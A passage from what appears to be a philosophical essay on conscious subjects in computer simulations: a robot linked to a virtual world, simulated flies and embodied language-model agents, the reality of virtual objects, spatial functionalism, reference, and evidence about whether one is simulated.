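With the robot, though, engineers would no longer have the original problem of finding a way into the subject's senses. Suppose the sensors in its metal skin store their readings in a hundred thousand memory locations, where the brain program reads them. The world program can write to the same locations without heating or scraping anything, and the brain program receives the same numbers either way.

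The designers would still have to work out the right numbers. In a hot shower, water breaks up on moving shoulders and steam enters the nose, and the world program has to calculate the result for every patch of skin quickly enough to keep up. This takes computing power and knowledge about bodies. The robot also needs a brain program that can use the numbers. If its designers never gave it a sense of temperature, temperature readings won't make it feel warm, just as a headset can't show colors to someone who has never been able to see.

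Smoke creates a further difficulty, and it makes Chalmers's suggestion about other routes look better than Godfrey-Smith allowed. Smoke stings the throat, which is a sensory input, but its carbon monoxide also enters the blood and starves the brain of oxygen. The person becomes confused because their brain is working badly, not because they have sensed something confusing. In the step m′ = f(m, s), the gas changes f, as do wine and a blow to the head.

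Writing to the robot's sensors won't reproduce this. The robot could sit in a burning virtual house, feel its throat sting and still think clearly. To muddle its thinking, the designers would have to let the world program interfere directly with the brain program, for instance by slowing parts of it when the empirical body breathes smoke. This is fairly easy on a computer. The character with a virtual brain needs no special arrangement, because virtual gas reaches its virtual neurons under the ordinary laws of its world. None of these experiences seems impossible for the robot, though some would need a wider link than the one in the toy. A wider link would also give the robot more evidence against dualism, because it would find that what happens to its body, such as drinking alcohol, affects how well it thinks.

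### Flies and game characters

Existing systems run the cycle on a far larger scale than the corridor. Some of the most detailed are simulated fruit flies. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the NeuroMechFly team used X-ray scans to build a virtual fly with 65 body segments and 122 degrees of freedom, the separate ways its joints can move. The first version walked and groomed itself. A later version followed another fly while a model of the fly visual system, based partly on a real fly's wiring, processed what it saw.

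Vaxenburg and colleagues built a different body, with 67 segments and 102 degrees of freedom, and simulated the air forces on its wings and the stickiness of its feet. An artificial neural network controls the body. They trained the network partly by reward and partly by having it imitate the recorded paths of real flies. The simulated fly walks, turns rapidly in flight and steers through winding trenches without hitting the sides.

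*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) comes closer to copying a fly's brain than that network does. Its controller is built on a map of the connections in a whole fly brain, taken from FlyWire, a project that reconstructed the brain down to its individual synapses. The model sorts the neurons into those that carry signals in, those that carry them out and those in between, which corresponds roughly to the path from s to a. Research continues on how well such brains and bodies fit together. *The cyborg fly* (2026) is subtitled "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins", and the title of another 2026 paper is a question: can a worm's brain control a fly's body?

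In terms of design, the fly in all of these models is in the same position as Chalmers's creatures. The brain model controls the body from outside the body's physics, and the fly's virtual head contains no neurons.

Their behavior is no evidence of consciousness. The flight network moves like a fly because its makers trained it to, and would do so whether or not it felt anything. The controller built on FlyWire may be more like a fly on the inside, but a map of connections leaves out much of what neurons do, including the electrical rhythms that Godfrey-Smith considers important. There is also no agreement that real flies are conscious, so even a perfect copy would leave open whether a simulated fly is conscious.

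Agents based on language models raise a different problem. In 2024 Shanahan thought it an obvious step to put conversational agents into simulated three-dimensional worlds, and he described how such an agent might work. A language model predicts the next *token* in a text, which is a word or piece of a word. Engineers could extend the model so that its tokens also stand for what an avatar sees and does. The model would then receive a stream of words and images and continue it with words and movements.

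Such an agent could be very persuasive, and users might come to treat it as a friend. But its makers would have trained it on an enormous record of human speech and action, so it would talk about its feelings as people do even if it had none. Shanahan calls this role play. He allows that researchers might one day find mechanisms inside such an agent that function like those behind human behavior, in which case he would no longer distinguish role play from the real thing. To find them, researchers would have to study the brain program itself, because they could observe only the avatar in the virtual world.

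## What the objects in a computed world are

Schwitzgebel argues that a virtual reality includes things nobody is experiencing, using an argument like this one. Suppose the robot and a human visitor wearing a headset walk down a virtual corridor and come to a closed door. The visitor says there is a dragon behind it, and the robot says there is a treasure chest. If there is a treasure chest in that room, the robot is right, although it has never seen the chest.

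Philosophers who think that objects depend on minds have long had trouble with objects that nobody perceives. George Berkeley and John Stuart Mill both considered the answer that such an object exists because someone would perceive it under the right conditions. Schwitzgebel applies this to the chest, which is there because anyone who opened the door in normal circumstances would experience it. Smithson (2025), in *The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects*, defends a class of such things, which he calls *phenomenal constructions*. These are concrete, perceivable things whose reality consists in a certain coherence among experiences. Some are public, and some exist while nobody perceives them.

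Schwitzgebel says there may be no single item in the computer that corresponds to the chest, such as a block of memory labeled "chest". Whatever underlies the chest could be spread over several machines, some of them controlled remotely, or it could be a process that starts only when the door opens.

### Computing on demand

Programmers often save work by computing part of a world only when somebody needs it. Suppose a virtual castle has a million rooms. Instead of storing them all, the world program can do the following:

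1. When a subject opens a door, the program checks whether it has a record of that room.
2. If it has none, it puts the room's number and a fixed starting number for the whole castle into a rule that gives the room's contents.
3. It sends the subject the sights and sounds of those contents.
4. It records any change the subject makes, such as taking a coin from the chest.

The same two numbers always give the same contents, so whoever opens room 412 finds a chest there. The robot was therefore right about the chest when it was in the corridor, even though the computer had no record of one at the time.

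But suppose the program picks the contents at random when the door opens. Before then, it isn't true that someone who opened the door would find a chest, or that they would find a dragon. By Schwitzgebel's test, neither the robot nor the visitor is right. There is still a room, since anyone who opened the door would find one. So a world computed on demand can contain unseen objects, but which ones depends on how the program would generate what no one has seen yet.

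The program also has to deal with things that change while nobody is watching. If the robot leaves a candle burning in room 412 and returns an hour later, the program can wait until then to work out how much wax is left. But if the candle sets fire to a curtain and smoke drifts under the door, the program can't wait for the robot to return. It can put off computing a room only as long as nothing in there affects what somebody perceives elsewhere.

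Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, relied on this kind of saving to argue that simulating the surroundings would take little computation. A simulation only has to keep its inhabitants from noticing irregularities. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and represent distant stars in highly compressed form. It may have to simulate ordinary objects in inhabited places continuously, but it can fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through an electron microscope. Computers are an exception, because people design them to produce checkable results from microscopic events that nobody observes. A simulated computer may therefore need continuous simulation down to its logic elements.

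Bostrom gave these rough estimates in 2003:

| What the computer simulates | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | About 10¹⁴ operations per second | Moravec's figure, from the cost of replicating a piece of the retina that scientists already understood |
| One human brain, by another method | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second | The number of synapses and how often they fire |
| Everything one person senses | About 10⁸ bits per second at most | The greatest bandwidth of the human senses |
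| The mental history of humankind | 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in total | 100 billion people living 50 years each |

The factors behind the last row actually multiply to between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷. Bostrom says his argument can tolerate errors of several orders of magnitude, so this makes little difference to it. He cited Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, enough to run all of that history in a small fraction of a second. He concluded that most of the computation in a convincing simulation would go into simulating the brains.

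The 10⁸ bits support this less strongly than they seem to. They measure how much data the world program has to deliver to a subject, but not how much computation it needs to produce that data. One bit on a virtual screen might be the result of a calculation that takes a year. Bostrom's figure for history also assumes that billions of minds share one world. If the robot is the only subject, the program still has to supply a street, weather and passers-by, so the surroundings might take up a much larger share of the total computation.

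A program can also save work by leaving out part of the world. Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation that contains only you, in your room, reading his essay. If the program can't produce Europe for someone who sets out to go there, Europe doesn't exist in that world, even if the room has a map of it on the wall. If the program would produce a detailed and consistent Europe on demand, Europe exists there in the same sense as the unseen chest.

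### Five senses of "real"

When the door opens and the robot sees the chest, the chest is an empirical object for it. Whether the chest is real is a further question. Chalmers defends *virtual realism*, the view that objects in virtual reality are real and not illusory. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argued for one version of this view, *virtual digitalism*, which holds that virtual objects are digital objects.

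According to *The Virtual as Personal*, David Chalmers thinks digital objects are related to bits as physical objects are related to atoms. In *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), a reply to seven commentaries, he clarified that by digital objects he means physical realizations of data structures, such as patterns of voltage in a computer's circuits, and not the structures a programmer can describe on paper.

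Chalmers distinguishes five things people mean when they call something real. Koch explains in *Chalmers on virtual reality* how Chalmers applies them to someone who visits a virtual world and knows the world outside, and to people who have lived in a perfect simulation all their lives.

| Sense of "real" | What it requires | Visited virtual world | Lifelong simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The thing exists | Yes | Yes |
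| Causal power | It can affect things or be affected by them | Yes | Yes |
| Mind-independence | Its existence doesn't depend on anyone's mind | Yes | Yes |
| Non-illusoriness | It is roughly as people believe it to be | Yes, for experienced users | Yes, for the most part |
| Genuineness | It is a real instance of its kind, as a real Rolex is | Usually no | Yes |

In the 2022 Prospect interview *Where simulation ends and reality begins*, Chalmers applied the list to a digital dog. The dog can hurt a user by biting, and it goes on sniffing around after the user has left. It need not be an illusion either, because people learn to see things in the light of what they know. For example, drivers see a car in the rear-view mirror as behind them, though strictly it appears in front. But the digital dog is not a real dog if real dogs must be biological.

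On Schwitzgebel's account, the unseen chest doesn't need anyone to be looking at it, but it exists because somebody would experience it if they opened the door. Whether this makes the chest mind-dependent is partly a matter of definition.

Computing on demand also causes a problem for digitalism, because no pattern of voltages corresponded to the chest before the door opened. A digitalist could say that the chest began to exist when the program computed it, but then the robot's claim in the corridor was false. Or a digitalist could identify the unseen chest with the rule and the numbers that would produce it. This fits the robot's claim but makes the chest an odd sort of object, since the same rule and starting number would also underlie every other unvisited room. Scattering a chest across several machines is less of a problem, because an ordinary chest is also a collection of separate atoms.

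Chalmers concludes from his list that a fully immersive virtual reality is at least 80 percent real. The interviewer objected that someone who meets four of the five criteria for being a doctor is not a doctor at all. The percentage does seem misleading, because the missing criterion may be the one we care about. For example, if a robot hopes to spend the coins back in the workshop, it is not enough that they exist and have causal powers.

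### Photons, bits and structure

The virtual chest isn't a genuine chest for the robot because the robot can compare it with chests outside the virtual world. If people have spent their whole lives in a simulation, everything they have ever called a chest is digital. Chalmers's main arguments concern such people, and he doesn't rule out that we are among them. He uses the term *simulation realism* for the view that the objects around them are real.

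Physicists identify photons, the particles of light, by what they do, such as travelling at a certain speed, carrying certain amounts of energy, and triggering detectors. Chalmers infers that photons are whatever plays this role. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play it, so on his view photons exist and are digital entities.

Some physicists have suggested that the world ultimately consists of bits, which is known as the *it-from-bit* hypothesis. If they were right, we would conclude that tables are made of bits, not that tables don't exist. Chalmers argues that if we are in a simulation, our world likewise consists of bits, and somebody created it. The bits might depend on something more fundamental, such as a computer in another universe. Most of our ordinary beliefs would be true in a created world made of bits, so most of them would also be true in a simulation.

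An opponent could say that a simulation contains the bits but not the tables and photons. The photon argument is Chalmers's reply to that. He develops the idea behind it in a more general argument, which compares a universe with a simulation of it:

1. Physical theories are about structure.
2. If we are in the unsimulated universe, our physical theories are true.
3. The simulated universe has the same structure as the unsimulated one.
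4. So if we are in the simulated universe, our physical theories are true there too.

"Structure" roughly means the mathematical pattern of how things vary and affect one another. The first premise is a popular view in the philosophy of physics, though many people feel that a theory of matter must describe more than a pattern.

The third premise conflicts with Bostrom's proposal for reducing computation. A simulation that leaves out the inside of the Earth and computes microscopic detail only for people with microscopes doesn't have the structure of an unsimulated universe. Most of the time, nothing in it plays the photon role. Its inhabitants could still be right about chests, rain and dinner, but their physicists would believe in countless particles that the program never computed. So the less a world program computes, the less of its inhabitants' physics Chalmers's argument can defend.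 In *Reality+*, he treats local and temporary simulations separately and draws only limited conclusions about them.

### Distance without a ruler

Someone might accept digital chests but object to digital distances. The chest seems to be two meters in front of the robot's empirical body, but the circuits that store the chest and the body may be side by side on one chip or on different continents. The distance the robot sees is therefore not the distance between the circuits.

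Chalmers's answer is *spatial functionalism*, on which space is whatever plays the role of space. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, describes this role in three parts:

- *Motion:* a thing's location changes continuously with time.
- *Interaction:* things that are closer together interact more.
- *Perception:* things at a certain distance tend to cause experiences as of things at that distance.

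The three-cell corridor from the previous section partly fits this description. The body can't get from cell 1 to cell 3 without passing through cell 2, and it can operate the switch only from cell 3. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 therefore play part of the role of places, wherever the computer stores them. But the body moves in jumps, and nobody perceives the corridor. The robot's world would have much finer steps and a conscious subject, and its digital relations would play the whole role of places.

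An object can fill part of the role without filling the rest. Game designers often paint distant mountains on the sky, where no player can reach them. If perception alone settled their location, the mountains would be ten kilometers away. But they play no part in motion or interaction, so they seem to have no location. *On Phenomenal Functionalism about the Properties of Virtual and Non-virtual Objects* (2019) challenges Chalmers's use of the idea that an object's properties depend on the experiences such objects typically cause in normal perceivers. The painted mountains suggest at least that experience alone should not determine an object's properties.

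Chalmers's *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World* compares space with color. Many philosophers now identify red with whatever physical property plays the role of causing experiences of red, even though we seem to see a red that covers the surface of a chair. Chalmers is a *realizer functionalist* about space. On this view, the role helps us identify the spatial property, much as "the tallest mountain" helps us identify Everest. Everest would still be Everest if another mountain were taller, and a property that plays the space role in our world might not play it in another possible world.

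Schwitzgebel describes an alternative in which experience not only helps us find the property but is also why things have it. On one plausible view, ice cream is sweet just because it tends to taste sweet to us. If distance works like sweetness, nothing is spatial independently of minds like ours. That affects whether the computer running a virtual world has to be in space.

### Horgan and the look of space

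The philosopher Terry Horgan rejects simulation realism. He thinks we are directly acquainted with spatial properties in experience, so we know what they are like and not just what they do. On his view, a brain in a vat would have the same experiences as an ordinary person and attribute the same properties to things around it. But nothing around it would have those properties, so its beliefs about the world would mostly be false. Horgan would presumably say the same about the robot and its chest.

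Chalmers agrees that experience presents space as having a certain nature, but denies that ordinary beliefs depend on space having that nature. He distinguishes two kinds of content, or ways an experience can represent the world. *Edenic content* represents things as being exactly as they look. In the Garden of Eden, an apple would be Red, meaning that a simple, primitive quality would cover its skin. Things would also be in Space, a single Euclidean container whose distances are the same for everyone.

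We have learned from science that our apples are not Red, but they are still red in the ordinary sense because they have a physical property that plays the role of redness. Similarly, according to modern physics, space is curved, distances vary with the observer's state of motion, and space may not be fundamental at all. If so, nothing is in Space. But as Chalmers points out, learning about relativity doesn't make it false that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Objects in a simulation likewise have color and space in the ordinary sense, even though they lack Color and Space.

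Horgan thinks that color experiences are always mistaken, while judgments such as "The apple is red" are often true. Chalmers asks why he doesn't say the same about space. Horgan answers that space, unlike color, is as it appears. He mentions motion, interaction and perception when he considers how science might show otherwise, but Chalmers replies that Edenic space also has those features. To defend his view, Horgan would need to explain how space could be as it appears despite relativity.

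This part of Chalmers's reply is convincing. If ordinary judgments about distance are still true given relativity, their truth can't require the world to be exactly as it looks. But Horgan doesn't need that requirement. He could say that our word "space" applies only to something similar enough to Space, and that curved physical space is far more similar to it than relations among voltages are. He does say that there are limits on what could count even as ordinary space, and that a simulation falls outside them.

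Chalmers finds these limits unclear. Horgan suggests that one limit is that the property must belong to objects we perceive, and he says that people in a simulation perceive no genuine objects. Chalmers answers that they perceive digital ones. Each philosopher relies on his own view of virtual objects, so the point can't settle the matter for anyone undecided. In the robot's case, the Edenic content was already false before it connected, because the workshop was not in Space either, yet the robot could find its way to the door.

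### Peacocke and the third dimension

Another philosopher, Christopher Peacocke, objects to the functional role itself. He imagines a world with two dimensions of space in which sounds occur and move about, as hurricanes do. Sounds affect only other sounds close to them in pitch, and they can move up and down in pitch as well as across the plane. Pitch therefore meets Chalmers's conditions on motion and interaction for a dimension of space, but Peacocke says it is still pitch and not a third dimension of space.

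If he is right, only the perceptual condition can distinguish space from pitch. Peacocke thinks this condition is circular, because it identifies space by the spatial experiences it causes, and we can't say what makes an experience spatial without mentioning space.

Chalmers avoids the circle by distinguishing Edenic from ordinary content. Spatial experiences are those that present things as being in Edenic Space. Ordinary space is whatever typically causes those experiences, so neither kind of space is defined in terms of itself. He adds that even someone who rejects Edenic properties can recognize their own spatial experiences and use that to find out what causes them.

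Chalmers also questions Peacocke's example of a world with two dimensions of space and one of pitch, because describing it that way nearly stipulates that pitch is not spatial. Realizer functionalism allows that something nonspatial could play the space role in some possible world, so Peacocke's world may be possible without refuting it. Chalmers prefers to ask what we would say if scientists found that pitch had always played the role of height in our own world, including causing our experiences of height. He thinks we would conclude that one dimension of space consists of pitch, not that nothing had ever been high up.

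Chalmers is less sure about a case in which pitch affects motion and interaction but nobody perceives it as a direction. A programmer could build something close to this by giving every player in a virtual world a channel number, letting players change channels one step at a time, and letting them touch only players on nearby channels. Hardly anyone would call the channel a direction if it didn't affect what players see, but if the program displayed it as height, players would probably say they were flying. This suggests that perception matters to what we call space, at least in worlds built for subjects like us. Chalmers would still like to develop a version of his account that leaves experience out, because physicists trying to explain how space emerges from something nonspatial would not want consciousness in their explanation.

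### Chests as props

A *virtual fictionalist* agrees that there are digital objects in the computer but denies that they are the chests and dragons people talk about. McDonnell and Wildman (2020), in *Virtual Reality*, argue for this view against Chalmers and reject both a weak and a strong version of realism. Their account builds on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which things in the world serve as props for imagination. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, the positions of the real stumps determine where the bears are in the game, but there are no actual bears.

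*Valuable fictions*, a Collège de France talk abstract, also treats virtual objects as posits in games of make-believe, and treats the digital objects, which do exist, as props that guide the games. McDonnell and Wildman say that their theory covers virtual reality as well as novels, paintings and other representations, and that it better describes what taking part is like. On this view, when the visitor runs from the virtual dragon, the program supplies images and sounds, and she imagines a dragon.

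Koch attacks Chalmers's list of senses with a similar example. Two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out scenes from *The Lord of the Rings*, and a bystander says that Gandalf has just saved Frodo's life. The performers exist, affect things and don't vanish when the bystander leaves, and no adult mistakes them for wizards and hobbits. The scene therefore meets the same four criteria as the virtual chest, yet it is plainly a fiction, so meeting them can't be enough to make something real rather than fictional.

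Chalmers had anticipated part of this. He accepts that role-playing games involve fictions but denies that virtual worlds generally do, since two people can meet in *Second Life* and simply talk. Koch replies by adding to this example a café near a beach and a waiter who brings coffee. The conversation is real, but the beach and the coffee seem to be fictions.

Chalmers also argues that virtual objects must be digital objects, because virtual objects have causal powers that only digital objects really have. Koch points out that similar reasoning would prove that the man in the costume is Gandalf. He prefers *object-fictionalism*. On this view, the bystander makes a real claim that the performers have just done something that counts, in the story, as Gandalf saving Frodo. Her claim would be false if they had done something else. In the same way, "The chest is open" could be a true report about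 a computer, given what counts as a chest in the game.

Koch's argument shows that having causal powers doesn't settle the matter, but the remaining disagreement is small. Both sides accept that the computer contains a digital object, that this object affects users, and that it is not a chest by the standards of people outside the virtual world. They disagree about whether "the virtual chest" refers to that digital object or to a chest that users imagine.

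The answer may also vary with the kind of object. A virtual calculator really calculates, so Chalmers counts it as a calculator. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, replies that games and virtual realities always reproduce only some features of their originals. A virtual chest might open and hold coins but have no smell and never rot. Whether it still counts as a chest depends on what chests are for.

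Fictionalism also has to explain why virtual actions can do real harm. *Virtual fictional actions* considers the objection that if everything in virtual reality is make-believe, a user who gropes someone on a social platform can't seriously wrong them. It replies that the actions happen within the fiction, with users as actors or characters. This reply seems promising, since an actor on a stage can really hurt another actor. Similarly, if a virtual dragon burns the robot and the robot is in pain, the pain is real whether or not the dragon is fictional.

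### A subject that has never known another world

The visitor and the robot both know what chests are like outside, but a conscious game character that has lived in the castle since the program created it would not. It would believe, not imagine, that there is a chest in room 412, and would walk there and take out a coin to buy bread. If make-believe requires imagining things, this character isn't engaged in it.

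A fictionalist can reply that someone can take part in a fiction without knowing it. In the children's game, a stump in the undergrowth counts as a bear even if no child has noticed it. The castle's designers might have decided that a certain pattern of voltages counts as a chest in their story, and the character might be living in that story unawares. Similarly, the hero of the film *The Truman Show* (1998) has unknowingly lived since birth on a television set where everyone else is an actor.

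So the chest need not be a fiction for the character, even if the designers treat it as one. The character and its neighbors have always used the word "chest" for things like the one in room 412. They have no other chests to compare these with, so the missing smell is not a defect. Koch restricts his fictionalism to temporary visits for a related reason. He grants that objects in a permanent and perfect simulation would meet all five criteria and would be real.

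If the robot and the character share a table and both accept the views Koch combines, the robot should say that the coffee is a fiction and the character should say that it is genuine. They can both be right, because they can agree about everything the liquid does and still apply the word "coffee" by different standards, the robot's from outside the castle and the character's from within it. If the robot stays for fifty years, its standard may gradually change, and there may be no particular day on which the coffee becomes genuine for it.

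Their agreement would not extend to the waiter. Grace Helton, another philosopher who has commented on *Reality+*, argues that the right structure may be enough for a table but not for another mind. Chalmers agrees that structure alone doesn't guarantee consciousness, since he is a structuralist about the physical world but not about experience. Bostrom mentions simulations that contain "shadow-people", simulated only well enough to keep the conscious inhabitants from noticing anything odd, though he is unsure whether this is possible or would save much computation. If the waiter is a shadow-person, the character is mistaken in thinking that the waiter enjoys its company, even if its beliefs about the coffee are true.

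## What such a subject can think and know about its situation

The robot and the game character may mean different things by the same word, even when they use it for the same thing. Both look at a tree in the courtyard of the virtual castle and say, "That's a tree." The robot learned the word from the apple trees behind the workshop, during the years it spent in the physical world before it connected. The character has been in the castle for its whole existence.

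### One word, two kinds of tree

According to *semantic externalism*, what a word refers to depends partly on what the speaker has interacted with, not only on what is in the speaker's head. If two people have the same vague picture in mind when they say "Anna" but have met different Annas, their words refer to different women. Externalists usually say something similar about words for natural kinds, such as "tree" and "water".

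On this view, the character's word refers to the digital trees it has climbed and heard its neighbors talk about, so its sentence is true. The robot's word refers to living things with cells and sap, so when the robot first arrives, its sentence is strictly false, or true only in the loose way that "That's a tree" is true of a painting. Even if both brain programs stored the same information about trees, their words would refer to different things because the words have different histories.

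Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, consider copying an organic mind's brain state into a simulation. They presume that the mind's thoughts would still refer to the same things, at least at first. This is even more plausible for the robot, because the computer that now uses the word is the same one that learned it behind the workshop.

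What the robot's words refer to may change later, though probably not for every word at once. If the robot names the courtyard tree Old Tom, that name refers to a digital object from the start. The name of the engineer who built the robot will keep referring to her however long the robot stays away. The word "tree" is somewhere in between. After thirty years, nearly everything the robot believes about trees comes from digital ones, and it would be pedantic to say the robot speaks falsely when it tells the character "I'll be under the tree".

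The robot remembers falling out of a tree behind the workshop. If its word "tree" now refers only to digital trees, "I once fell out of a tree" has become false, although the robot did fall out of a physical one. More plausibly, the word has widened to cover both kinds. A robot that goes back to the workshop every weekend might instead use the word in two separate senses, as people do with "mouse".

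### Saying "I am in a computer simulation"

Hilary Putnam used semantic externalism against the worry that one might be a brain in a vat, with a machine supplying all one's experiences. A brain that had always been in a vat would never have dealt with real vats, so it could not refer to them by saying "vat". Schneider and Olum set out a similar argument about simulations, which they go on to reject:

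1. Suppose that I am a computer simulation and I say, "I am a computer simulation."
2. My words "computer simulation" refer to the kind of thing I have dealt with, which is a program running on a computer in my simulated world.
3. I am not a program of that kind, so my sentence is false.
4. If I am not a computer simulation at all, my sentence is also false.
5. So the sentence is false whenever I say it, and I can't be a computer simulation.

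Suppose the castle library has a computer on which the character plays games. According to this argument, when the character wonders whether it is in a computer simulation, it is wondering whether it is inside something like one of those games, and the answer is no.

The argument doesn't work for the robot, at least when it first connects. The robot learned the phrase "computer simulation" in the workshop, perhaps while helping to build the castle, so its sentence "I am in a computer simulation" refers to the kind of thing it is in, and is true. "I am a computer simulation" would be false, but only because the robot's brain isn't part of the world program. If thirty years in the castle changed what the phrase refers to, "I am in a computer simulation" would become false while the robot was still in the same simulation, which would be an odd reason for reassurance.

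Schneider and Olum reply that even if a human and a sim think different thoughts when they say the sentence, neither can tell from the inside which thought it is having, so the argument can't help a thinker find out whether it is a human or a sim. They also deny that the thoughts have to differ. "Brain" names a natural kind, but "computer simulation" is a more general term, and the idea of a computer is essentially mathematical, as Alan Turing's formal definition shows. Sims and biological humans can share that idea even if the sims have only ever used simulated computers.

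This seems right, because the character could learn from the library computer what a computation is, and that idea isn't limited to computations inside the castle. The character also needs the idea of one thing producing another, which it can get by watching rain fill a bucket. It can then think, correctly, that something produces the whole castle in the way the library computer produces its games. Unlike "computation," "tree" has no mathematical definition, so the character may be unable to think about biological trees in the same way. Putnam's approach isn't popular as an answer to skepticism either. In a 2020 survey reported in Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+*, only 8 percent of respondents chose semantic externalism as the strongest response to skepticism about the external world.

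### The desk as evidence

If the character can think that it is in a simulation, it can ask whether it has evidence for or against that thought. Humans can ask the same about themselves. Chalmers discusses a view, which he associates with the philosopher Brian Weatherson, that people who see real desks have evidence unavailable to sims.

*Externalists about evidence* think that when someone sees a wooden desk, the desk itself is part of their evidence, along with how it looks and feels. A perfect sim would have the same experience but no wooden desk in front of it, so it would not have the same evidence. On this view, even if most beings with a person's experiences are sims, most beings with that person's evidence are not, so the person can be confident of not being a sim.

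Peacocke makes the related claim that someone can know they are not in a simulation. Nobody can see that something is a cube unless it is one, so he thinks seeing that it is a cube can be evidence that lets someone know it is. He also thinks philosophical reflection can show that a simulation contains no real cubes. Someone who knows both things can deduce that they are not in a simulation.

On these views, if somebody connects the robot to a perfect replica of the workshop while it is switched off for the night, in the morning it will have less evidence than it had the day before, but it can't notice the loss. The character has never had that sort of evidence. If it looks at its own desk and reasons as Peacocke does, it will reach the wrong conclusion. Chalmers imagines sims making this kind of argument, but he isn't sure how much trouble it causes for externalists, who can answer that the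 sim lacks the evidence it claims to have.

Chalmers sees that externalists won't be satisfied by the objection that people can't tell whether they have the evidence of a real desk. Externalists think having the evidence is enough, even if one doesn't know one has it. He could also say that the sim sees a real, digital desk, but he doesn't want to assume virtual realism at this point and relies instead on a series of examples.

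Suppose a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, selected at random, have just received a drug that makes them hallucinate a normal environment. You seem to see a cat. Chalmers says you should be only 50 percent confident that you are seeing one, even if you did not in fact receive the drug. Similarly, if you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms, you should be 90 percent confident that the one in front of you is a hologram, even if it is real. Suppose you also know that in nine out of ten worlds, all apparent tables are simulations. If nothing suggests that your world is special, you should be 90 percent confident that you are a sim.

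Most externalists can accept this, because they already allow other information to outweigh what a person sees. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds the more radical view that someone looking at a real zebra might still know that it is a zebra, even though believing it would be unreasonable. Chalmers replies that even on her view, people in the nine-in-ten case would be unreasonable to believe that they are not sims.

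The examples are convincing, but in each you first learn how common the fakes are. Chalmers acknowledges that his reply to Peacocke depends on Bostrom's simulation argument, which is supposed to make it a serious possibility that we are sims. Someone who agrees with Godfrey-Smith that hardly anyone would bother to create such sims has learned no comparable fact about sims, so they can agree with Chalmers about the zebras in the zoo and still reject his conclusion about sims.

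Chalmers also assumes that you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of the beings with experiences like yours, unless you have a special reason to favor some of them. Adam Elga's story of Dr. Evil tests this principle. Dr. Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. The Earth's defenders create ten exact duplicates of him and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. If the principle is correct, he is ten times as likely to be a duplicate as the original, and he should not press the button. But many philosophers think that the original has reason to believe he is the original.

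Engineers could put the robot in a similar position by copying its brain program. Schneider and Olum say that if you know somebody will copy your brain state into 100 simulations tonight, tomorrow you should think the odds are 100 to 1 that you are in one of them, assuming the simulations count as observers you could be.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a case of this kind for AI agents whose source code is available. Before two agents decide whether to cooperate, a device shows them a simulation of their encounter, in which the simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a small chance of refusing to run each simulation. If that chance is 1 percent, there are on average 99 simulated encounters for each real one. An agent can't tell whether its encounter is real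 or simulated, and it gains from cheating only in the real one, so it can be rational for both agents to cooperate.

These agents know how the world works and that it contains simulations, and are unsure only of their own place in it. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether humans are in a simulation, because a human who discovered they were in one would have to change their whole picture of the world. The robot would be in the agents' position after a night of copying, while the character, who has never heard of a workshop, would be in a human's.

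### A castle without a kingdom

Suppose the character learns that it is in a simulation. If virtual realism is true, the character can keep its beliefs about the tree and the coffee. But Schwitzgebel argues that it would still have no good reason to assume that its world is large or will last.

He describes two possibilities. In a *toy simulation*, the creators have small purposes, such as answering a research question or impressing a potential mate, and they make the world only as big as they need. They might set it to run for two hours of its inhabitants' time. In a *random simulation*, nobody designed the world. The base level consists of infinitely many randomly constituted computing systems, which execute every possible program. Only a tiny proportion of them produce subjects who can wonder about reality, and most of those may fall into disorder soon afterwards.

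Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, asks how confident we should be that, if we live in a simulation, it contains roughly everything we care about. It might contain only one city, with a false screen at the edge. Residents who left would stop existing and later reappear with false memories of their trip. Or the simulation might have started ten years ago, with its fossils and old buildings already in place. If the character's castle started running last spring, the character never had the childhood it remembers, and the king it has heard of across the mountains may not exist.

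Chalmers answers that a small world would be hard to fake. Suppose only New York exists, and he remembers a long video call there with Schwitzgebel, who was apparently in California. Something had to produce Schwitzgebel's side of the conversation, and Chalmers would probably have noticed a crude model. The simulators would therefore need something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel, and then of everyone else New Yorkers remember having rich conversations with, which would soon mean simulating billions of people. Schwitzgebel thinks they could simulate less than this and fix any inconsistencies afterwards by rewriting the inhabitants' memories.

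An isolated castle would be easier to simulate convincingly than New York because its inhabitants have less contact with the outside world. Chalmers allows that simulators might be able to simulate only a fairly isolated population from an earlier period, before modern travel and communication. If hardly anyone leaves the castle and news of the king arrives twice a year, the program has to generate little of the world beyond it.

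Chalmers also points out that large simulations contain more people. Suppose there are a million simulations of one person alone in a room and one simulation of a planet with a billion people. A simulated person is then a thousand times as likely to be on the planet as alone in a room. Schwitzgebel accepts this kind of reasoning but worries about the resources large simulations require. Human beings run many small simulations, and their planet-sized ones, such as climate models, include people only as aggregates.

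Chalmers replies that the example already allows for small simulations needing fewer resources, by making them a million times as common. They would have to be about a billion times as common before a person was as likely to be in one as on the planet. But nobody knows the real ratio, and the calculation assumes that at least one large simulation exists. Chalmers tentatively says that if we are in a simulation, the probability that it is a small one is at least one in ten. Schwitzgebel wants a "substantial" probability and suggests 10, 50 or 90 percent, so they may disagree only slightly.

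The robot has less reason than the character to doubt its situation inside the castle, because its past in the workshop doesn't depend on when the castle started running, and it may have read the documentation for the world program. But it can raise all the same doubts about the workshop, and with those it is no better off than the character.

### Memories under someone else's control

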